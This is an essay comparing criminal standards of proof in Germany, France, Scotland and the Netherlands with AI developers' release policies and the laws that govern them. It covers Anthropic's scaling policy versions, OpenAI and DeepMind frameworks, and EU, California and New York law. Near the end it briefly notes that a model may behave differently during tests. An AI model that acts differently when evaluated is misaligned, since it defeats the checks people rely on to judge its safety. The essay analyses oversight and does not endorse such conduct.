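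A German court must give written reasons for a conviction. According to Ambos, the higher courts have used this duty to change what free evaluation of evidence means. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice held that the trial judge's personal certainty was decisive, and that he could set aside objectively possible doubts. By 1958 it required judges relying on circumstantial evidence to connect the pieces without gaps and consider them from every relevant angle. In recent decades it has insisted that the judge's certainty rest on grounds an outsider can follow. A judgment that contradicts logic, common experience or established science may be overturned on appeal.

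Suppose a modern German court tries Veit. Unlike judges under Roman-canon law, its judges can convict him on the neighbour's testimony and the bloodstained knife. But they must explain why they believed the neighbour and how they assessed Veit's statement that he had just slaughtered a pig. If they overlooked that statement, an appeal court could quash the conviction and order a new trial. A French jury of 1792 could have overlooked it without anyone finding out.

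Over time, some of these requirements have become fixed rules. For example, a German court must find a driver unfit to drive if he has at least 1.1 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. Ambos cites a commentator who observes that this leaves no room for free evaluation. The rule goes further than a negative rule because it requires the court to make a finding. It causes little trouble because the measurement is good and the link between alcohol and bad driving does not vary much with the circumstances.

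Damaška argues from developments like these that both the old system and the new one lie somewhere between complete regulation and complete freedom. He attributes the contrast between rule-bound judges of the old regime and free modern ones to nineteenth-century polemic. Modern continental judges must take certain steps before they reach a finding, and must disregard some kinds of evidence, however persuasive. Legal scholars usually deny that most of these constraints are rules of law, but Damaška thinks this is unrealistic. English and American jurors are freer in practice, but judges instruct them on how to treat evidence, and he finds that these instructions have much in common with Roman-canon doctrine.

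Damaška is right that "free" describes only part of what these judges do, but the argument can be taken too far. No German rule requires two witnesses to prove murder, and when an appeal court asks for better reasons, the trial judge can still reach the same result again.

### What free evaluation gets wrong

When jurors give no reasons, a convicted person may not know why they were convicted. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) concerned Richard Taxquet, whom a court in Liège tried in 2003 with seven others for the murder of a Belgian politician. An informer had told the police that Taxquet had helped plan the murder. The police would not name the informer, no investigating judge had questioned him, and he was only repeating what someone else had told him. The trial court said his information was not evidence in itself.

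The jury had 32 questions to answer, four of them about Taxquet. Two were whether he was guilty of the killing and whether it was premeditated, and the other two were the same questions about the attempted murder of the politician's partner. The questions on guilt listed almost every legal way of taking part in a crime, from committing it to inciting it in a speech. The jury answered "yes" to all four, and Taxquet received twenty years in prison. He could not tell what the jurors thought he had done, or whether the informer's story had influenced them.

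The Strasbourg court found the trial unfair. The French text of *Taxquet c. Belgique* (2010) explains that the questions were not precise or fitted to each defendant, even when read with the indictment, and that the answers did not show which evidence and facts had persuaded the jury. However, the court did not require every jury to give reasons. An article abstract on the ECHR Blog (2011) notes that unexplained verdicts by English-type juries remain compatible in principle with a fair trial, though its author saw hints of a stricter view. The accused must be able to understand the verdict, and an indictment, well-drafted questions or the chance of an appeal may help with that.

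This standard leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights accepted another jury verdict because it considered the safeguards adequate. Seven judges dissented, arguing that the verdict did not meet the requirements of the Taxquet judgment because the jury had not explained why it held the defendant guilty and criminally responsible.

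Belgium had already changed its law in December 2009, after an earlier ruling in Taxquet's favour. Its jurors now give reasons for a guilty verdict with the help of professional judges (Septentrion, 2011). France's constitutional court upheld the old system in April 2011 (Conseil constitutionnel, 2011), but Parliament changed it anyway. Since January 2012, French courts that try serious crimes have had to issue a sheet setting out the main points that convinced them (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 4084*). The instruction of 1791 survives, but the version reproduced by French Business Law now begins with the words "subject to the requirement to give reasons". It still tells jurors that the law does not ask them to account for how they became convinced.

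Secret voting is compatible with written reasons because a professional judge writes the sheet after the jurors and judges have voted. But this limits what the reasons can reveal. If six people voted to convict because of a fingerprint and three because they disliked the defendant's manner, the sheet will probably mention the fingerprint. A judge sitting alone can also write a respectable explanation for a conclusion he reached on other grounds. Ambos argues that jurors who give no reasons may still have reasoned, and that twelve people who have to argue with one another may reason better than a single judge. Even so, written reasons give the convicted person something to challenge. France has also allowed appeals in these cases since 2001, and a second court with a larger jury hears the whole case again.

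Another failure is inconsistency. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal cases that juries had tried in front of them. *The American Jury* (1966) reports that judge and jury agreed in roughly three-quarters of the cases, and that the jury was usually more lenient when they disagreed. The result of a trial therefore often depended on who evaluated the evidence, though the study cannot show who was right. Appeals can reduce such differences where courts give reasons, as in Germany, but do less where there is only a verdict to review.

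Free evaluation has not cured the old weakness for confessions either. The Innocence Project, an American organisation that uses DNA tests to reopen convictions, counted 375 people whom such tests had cleared between 1989 and 2020. False confessions had played a part in 29 per cent of these cases. The figure doesn't mean that 29 per cent of confessions are false, since DNA can clear people only in certain kinds of case, mostly rapes and murders. But it does show that judges and jurors, with no rule telling them what a confession was worth, often believed false ones. (Mistaken eyewitnesses, the other foundation of Roman-canon full proof, played a part in about 69 per cent.)

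Many of these confessions would have passed the Carolina's check on details. Brandon Garrett examined around forty of them in *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010) and found that nearly all contained specific details of the crime. In many cases the police had probably revealed the details during questioning, often without meaning to.

Exclusion rules are meant to deal with part of this problem. German courts may not use a statement that interrogators obtained through ill-treatment or deception, even if the accused consents to its use. This removes much of the incentive to extract confessions by force. But the rule depends on how the police questioned the suspect, so if an exhausted or suggestible person confesses falsely after lawful questioning, the court will still hear the confession and have to decide how much weight to give it.

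### The rules that survived

The Netherlands has kept the combination of a legal minimum of evidence and personal conviction that most German states abandoned. Its Code of Criminal Procedure forbids a court to convict on the accused's own statements alone, so a confession, which used to be full proof, now always needs support. The code also bars a court from finding an offence proved "exclusively on the basis of the statement of one witness", in Ambos's translation. A third provision requires the court to be convinced.

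They have kept it in a mild form. Support for a witness's account can come from an object, a document or a forensic test instead of a second witness, and it does not have to confirm every part of the story. A Dutch court could convict Veit on the neighbour's word and the knife. The rule matters when the witness's word is the only evidence. This milder form avoids the worst fault of the Roman-canon rule, which excluded good circumstantial evidence.

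Scotland requires corroboration, meaning support from a second, independent source, for nearly all crimes. The rule comes from case law and isn't set out in any single statute. In its usual form, it requires evidence from at least two sources both that the crime was committed and that the accused committed it. Confessions need support too, although a confession containing details only the criminal would know needs very little. Garrett's findings are a reason to worry about that exception.

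The Scottish rule has been hardest on victims of rape, which usually happens without witnesses. This is Duport's objection that the law gives an advantage to offenders who avoid being seen. Under a 1997 decision, evidence that a woman was seen in distress soon after an alleged rape could support her statement that she had not consented, but not her statement that intercourse had taken place. In the *Lord Advocate's Reference No. 1 of 2023*, seven judges overruled this decision, holding that her distress could corroborate her account of the rape as a whole and that prosecutors did not need separate corroboration for each element of the crime. In 2024 nine judges went further and ruled that what a complainer had told another person shortly after the event could also provide support.

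These decisions allow prosecutions that the old rule prevented. They also weaken the idea of an independent source, since the distress and the later statement both come from the person whose account needs support. A third party can confirm that she was crying, but knows the cause only from her. But people rarely fake distress in front of a friend within minutes of an event, so the evidence may still be good. The Scottish judges at least changed the rule openly and gave their reasons, whereas medieval courts often kept a strict rule and worked around it.

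The United States has a much stricter rule for one crime, treason. Article III of the Constitution allows a conviction only "on the Testimony of two Witnesses to the same overt Act" or "on Confession in open Court". The framers knew how easily English governments had used treason charges against their opponents. In 1945 the Supreme Court relied on the clause to overturn the conviction of Anthony Cramer, who had met a German saboteur in New York. Two federal agents had watched the men drink and talk together, but the Court held that this did not show Cramer giving any help to the enemy.

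A strict rule attached to one label protects people only when the authorities use that label, and prosecutors can avoid the clause by choosing another charge. The government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. It had charged them with conspiracy to commit espionage, which does not require two witnesses.

Few other courts have wanted a general rule against convicting on one witness. Ambos notes that international criminal courts reject it as inconsistent with the free evaluation of evidence. The European Court of Human Rights takes a middle course for an accomplice who testifies in return for immunity. If that testimony is decisive, the court asks whether the trial had enough safeguards, which leaves national judges to work out what is enough.

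Damaška thinks that negative rules still have a future. He argues that well-chosen minimum requirements could be useful, though he doesn't want to restore the two-witness rule, and that they will become more acceptable as science extends into questions that courts now leave to common sense. The research on confessions is the sort of knowledge he has in mind. A judge who has seen a few dozen confessions may not know which were false, but researchers who compare confessions with DNA results can find out what the false ones had in common. Savigny's objection that every case is different is less persuasive against a rule based on such a comparison, provided that the rule forbids only convicting on the weak evidence alone.

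## What do AI developers and laws require before release today?

AI developers have also moved from fixed requirements towards judgement, and Anthropic made most of that move in under three years. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the state laws of California and New York require a company to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. These laws mostly require the company to write its own safety policy, disclose it and follow it. What a developer must show before release therefore depends first on its own policy. Anthropic's is the easiest to follow over time, because the company keeps the old versions online with a log of the changes.

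### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required certain protections to be in place if a model reached a described level of ability. Anthropic called these levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

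Some of the evidence requirements were numerical. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months and devote 1 per cent of computing effort to elicitation. It also had to keep a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms), so that the tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. The board approved the tests in advance.

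Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year, and its policy page still lists the failures (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had caused much risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. But the review also shows an advantage of the old rules, which set a fixed deadline and so made even a three-day delay an obvious breach. If a company promises only to test "regularly", it can be three months late without clearly breaking its promise.

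Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, replaced the predefined tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support an exact figure.

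Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how this worked. One capability threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft of its weights. To keep a model on the ordinary ASL-2 protections, the company had to do four things:

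- map the most likely and most harmful forms of attack
- produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from it
- forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of tests

None of these had a pass mark. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had done enough, and they did not need the consent of the board or the trust. But if Anthropic could not show what the policy required, it was committed to acting as though the model had crossed the threshold. This is a negative rule of proof, since it barred the company from concluding, without the required evidence, that a model was safe enough for ordinary protections.

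### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold nobody could rule out

Anthropic first applied that default on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It said in its announcement that it had clearly ruled out CBRN-3 for every earlier model but could not do so for this one, though it had not found that the model had reached that threshold.

Opus 4's system card, the technical report published with the model, describes one of the trials behind the decision. People had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent. The groups were small, and someone who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out, so a reasonable expert could have argued either that the model was dangerous or that it was not. Anthropic strengthened its protections because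 its policy required proof that the model was not dangerous. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, Opus 4 would probably have been released with the ordinary protections.

As a precaution, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with weapons, and tightened security around the model's weights. Users lost little beyond the occasional biology question blocked by mistake, and the company could still sell the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the ordinary protections.

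The default would have been much harder to follow one level higher, at ASL-4. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4 protections, and it did. But it had not yet specified those protections, and two months earlier it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before its models reached the level below. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out the need for ASL-4 protections, it would have had no finished standard to meet, and its policy would have required it to restrict deployment.

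Anthropic had also changed its policy eight days before the release. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by "sophisticated insiders", employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the danger from a model like Opus 4 comes mainly from large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened a requirement a week before announcing that it met it. The change may have been justified, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the risk or had found the old standard too hard to meet in time.

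### Version 3 and the "strong argument"

The kind of evidence that version 2 required became harder to produce as models improved. Anthropic had been able to rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That method stopped working once models could do such tasks. On 10 February 2026 the company announced, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold. Anthropic conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

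Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still lists capability thresholds, but now pairs each one with Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could help people with basic training to make a known biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections. The industry recommendation is that a developer "should make a strong argument" that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The text lists measures that such an argument will probably need, but none of them is sufficient under the policy.

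Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite. First, it found that a specific list of protections for future models was "overly rigid", and it cannot yet describe in detail the tests that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Second, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

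The first reason is a version of Savigny's argument against legal proof, that no general rule can specify when the evidence is enough. Anthropic also admits that, without such a rule, one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties, ideally under national regulation, to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they exist, the people who wrote an argument and their colleagues judge whether it is "strong".

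Critics mostly objected to the second reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, and others argued that Anthropic had broken its promises. As late as May 2025, the company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company.

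In Anthropic's defence, the promise was never unconditional. Version 2 had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic openly acknowledged the danger. But the critics are right that Version 3 gave up the general commitment without waiting for that to happen. Its introduction says of the feared race that "this situation has not yet arisen". The promise had also benefited the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for responsible practices.

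Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, as it calls them. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly has no close competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless rival, which was the company's original concern.

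Most of the numbers in Anthropic's policy now govern procedure. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier, and give the full text to at least 200 employees. The reports do not have to accompany each release, but it must publish a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the evidence is adequate. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only if their case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

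### When has AI research doubled its pace?

One threshold in version 3.4 does include numbers. It covers AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. A company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation.

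Anthropic defines the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings the progress of two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth. Each year's gains multiply those of the year before, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. At double the pace, a company would see 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling what researchers produce would not meet this definition unless it had this effect on the models.

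To meet the threshold, observed progress must be twice as fast as two baselines: the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline matters if progress from other sources slows. Suppose growth would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. That is twice the expected pace, since 3 × 3 = 9, but no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count this case, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. It must also be plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

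The rule sets a precise multiplier, but nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This difficulty arose in practice within months, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference far too small to detect with such rough estimates.

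On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling. Allowing forecasts makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Zinner notes that some of Anthropic's remain secret. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. That does not contradict the announcement, which concerned a trend rather than a single model.

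Reaching the threshold committed Anthropic to more security research, fuller logs of its AI development, and an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, but it did not automatically stop training or release. On 30 November the company went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause, but since April its policy had stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. The pause was therefore Anthropic's own decision, and the company can end it at its own discretion.

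### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework fixes what must follow once the company decides that a model has reached a capability threshold. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework does not specify what the safeguards for the "Critical" level are, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them.

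In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The OpenAI paper also described plans for tighter security in the company's research systems and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. Constantin put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. By the time OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, it was describing stronger safeguards for the release. Rules written this late can fit the model much better than rules written a year earlier, but the people writing them already know which model they want to release and what each safeguard will cost.

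The Safety Advisory Group relies on reports written by specialists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded these specialists' team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. Disbanding such a team would do less harm to a framework with fixed thresholds, because other people could still run the tests and check the scores against the thresholds.

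OpenAI may extend its requirements to the training stage. In September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its output. It is working on a framework for this.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case before any public release, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. For the levels that concern AI research, the company now also requires this process before large-scale internal use. Reaching an alert threshold leads to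 a closer look, much as strong signs under the Carolina led to further inquiry, and the final decision rests on judgement.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave themselves room to do less if competitors are less careful. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

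### What the law adds

GovAI observes that laws in Europe, California and New York built on company frameworks like these. All three require developers to write a framework but let them decide most of its content.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
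| Who must comply | Companies that sign it and whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, on a test close to California's |
| What the developer chooses | Its risk tiers, acceptance criteria and safety margins | Its capability thresholds and how to assess them | Much the same as in California |
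| Who can step in | The European Commission, which can impose fines and order a model's withdrawal | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

The European code comes closest to regulating the release decision. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must write acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it will accept the risk. These are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons.

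It must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for changes after release. In the opening example's biology test of 100 problems, a company that put the dangerous tier at 50 might require a score under 40, because users may find better ways to question the model. The code requires a margin without setting its size, which avoids the problem Anthropic had the year before, when it abandoned its own sixfold buffer because it could not justify the figure. A margin of two points can satisfy the code if the company can defend it to an outside authority.

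SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below the level at which OpenAI counts a harm as severe. But the law sets no limit on the probability of such an incident, and it gives no official the power to block a release because the risk is too high.

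New York nearly went further with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Applying that standard would have required judgement rather than a numerical threshold, but a court could have disagreed with the developer about the risk itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

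None of these laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm or a pass mark on any test. Their numbers determine who must comply, what counts as a catastrophe and how quickly a company must report. For evidence, the laws hold developers to the standards they have written for themselves. This gives the developers' promises legal force, but it puts those who make precise promises at a disadvantage. A company that publishes "we will not release a model that scores over 50" breaks the law in California if it releases one that scores 57. It is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to provide a strong argument. Companies can also keep their ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic, for example, deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework.

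Some developers now want stricter laws. Amodei proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The last two would probably need a measure of capability that every company must use. OpenAI's leaders have suggested one based on how well a model predicts text.

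## How far does a criminal trial resemble a release decision?

A court and a release committee both have to act before they can be certain, and for both, one mistake is usually much worse than the other. Release is more like conviction than acquittal, because it is the act that can do the graver harm, so whoever wants to release a model should have to justify it. The presumption of innocence does not justify releasing every model that nobody has proved dangerous. Courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction does a person a grave injustice, and a company that has to delay a product suffers nothing comparable.

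### Who has to prove what

Safety cases already follow this pattern, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. The parts then line up as follows:

| | Criminal trial | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The prosecution | The developer |
| What they must prove | The accused committed the crime | The model is safe enough for its stated use |
| What happens if they fail | Acquittal | No release for now |
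| The graver error | Convicting an innocent person | Wrong release |
| Who suffers from it | The convicted person | Anyone the harm reaches, including people who never used the model |
| The other error | Acquitting a guilty person | Wrong refusal |
| Who suffers from it | Past and future victims | The developer and the people the model would have helped |

The law could also put the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists several ways to give an agency power over dangerous models, including one in which the agency could act only by going to court. A draft bill from the company takes this route, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Release would be the default, and to stop one, the Commerce Department would have to bring a federal judge evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe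 about the size of those described in California's SB 53.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer must produce the evidence. An agency could take action against a company merely for failing to publish its reports or for giving an outside evaluator too little access. If enforcement goes through the courts, the government has the duty to persuade.

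The weight of that duty depends on what the government has to prove. If the evidence leaves a 2 per cent chance that a model will enable a catastrophe, a government that must prove a catastrophe is more likely than not will lose. If it only has to prove a significant risk, it may win, but the judge must first decide whether 2 per cent is significant.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simple calculation gives one answer. Let B be the gain from releasing a safe model and L the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and count holding a model back as zero. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected result of releasing it is

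(1 − p) × B − p × L

Release is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means that p × (B + L) must be smaller than B. The rule is therefore to release only if

p < B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 999, the limit is 1/1,000, or 0.1 per cent, so the decider must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the model is safe. If the loss is ten times as large, the limit falls to about 0.01 per cent. Although the formula is exact, its result depends on L, which is a guess about disasters that have not happened.

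The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* uses the same reasoning to derive a standard for convictions. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/(10 + 1), or about 91 per cent.

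This standard does not guarantee that ten guilty people will go free for every innocent person convicted, because the ratio depends on which cases come to court. Suppose a court tries 100 people who are each 95 per cent likely to be guilty and 20 who are each 50 per cent likely, and it convicts the first group and acquits the second. On average, it will convict 5 innocent people and acquit 10 guilty ones, a ratio of two to one.

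The calculation also assumes that the decider counts everyone's gains and losses. An AI company keeps much of the gain from a release, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the company keeps the whole gain of 1 but expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, the risk it can accept in its own interests rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, roughly ten times too high.

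Strict liability would reduce this gap by making companies pay for the harm their products cause even if they were not careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported growing support for it in October, but warned that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Strict liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe how American law deals with this problem in nuclear power by capping the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do.

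Another remedy is to have someone other than the developer set the standard. AI developers mostly still set their own, whereas prosecutors do not decide how much proof a conviction needs. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A criminal trial concerns an event that has already happened, and nothing the court does later can change whether the defendant committed the crime. Whether a model is safe depends partly on what millions of people will do with it and how closely the company monitors them. A parole board's task is more similar because it has to predict what a prisoner will do, but its mistakes seldom affect more than a few people.

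Courts can also decide each charge separately, convicting someone of theft and acquitting him of murder, whereas a company has to make one release decision that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and every other danger. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled method for combining such different risks, or even for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Trials and release decisions also differ in who supplies and checks the evidence. In a trial, the defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for flaws in the prosecution's case. Kierans and colleagues observe that AI companies, or evaluators they hire, do most of the safety checking, while competition rewards speed. The people whom a wrong release would hurt have no equivalent of a defence lawyer. In this respect the developer is more like the magistrate who needed a confession and was also responsible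 for checking it than like a modern prosecutor.

Some of this can be fixed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in outsiders specifically to find faults in the developer's argument. Anthropic warns that companies may go "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient reviewer, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Outsiders will still have trouble with a model that behaves differently during tests, a problem that courts do not have with physical evidence.

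The most useful difference is that a release can be limited and reversed. A developer can start with a few vetted customers, keep the model on its own servers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if test results are not good enough. A criminal court that finds the evidence too weak cannot order changes to the defendant and then reconsider its verdict.

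Restricting a release can change how much proof it needs. Suppose giving the model only to vetted hospitals brings a tenth of the gain, 0.1, but cuts the possible loss from 999 to about 1. The limit becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent, so evidence far too weak for a general release could justify this one. A smaller release needs less proof only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. If both shrink to a tenth, the limit stays at 0.1 per cent.

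Early modern judges did something similar when they sentenced people to forced labour on evidence too weak for an execution. But forced labour produced no evidence about the prisoner's guilt, while a limited release produces new evidence about the model. A company loses the option of a limited release if it publishes the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that anyone can then download the model and run it anywhere. The company cannot get the copies back, so this kind of release, like an execution, is irreversible.

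### Can a bare statistic be enough?

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the case of the gatecrasher to challenge the idea that evidence is sufficient whenever it reaches a required probability. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is therefore 50.1 per cent, just over the usual civil threshold of 50 per cent. By that standard, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, taking money from the 499 who had paid.

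Most people think the organisers should lose, and a higher probability does not make them much more comfortable with a verdict for the organisers. In a related puzzle, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard. Few people would convict a prisoner chosen at random from the hundred solely because he is 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

Philosophers disagree about why. Some argue that the statistic would be the same whatever the individual had done, so it cannot help distinguish the guilty from the innocent, though others dispute the mathematics. Some say that a case based only on a statistic is suspiciously thin, and that the court should hold the missing evidence against the party who ought to have supplied it. That makes sense when better evidence exists, but in the rodeo example there is none. A minority think the reluctance is just a prejudice, since people readily convict on eyewitness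 testimony that is often less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some American appeal courts have accepted a DNA match from a database search as enough to convict without other evidence.

In the equivalent AI case, a developer points out that only one in 5,000 earlier models proved unsafe, or 0.02 per cent, which is well below the limit of 0.1 per cent. In the rodeo case, a spectator who paid can complain that the court is punishing him for what other people did. That objection does not apply to AI, because judging a model on the record of other models does not wrong the model.

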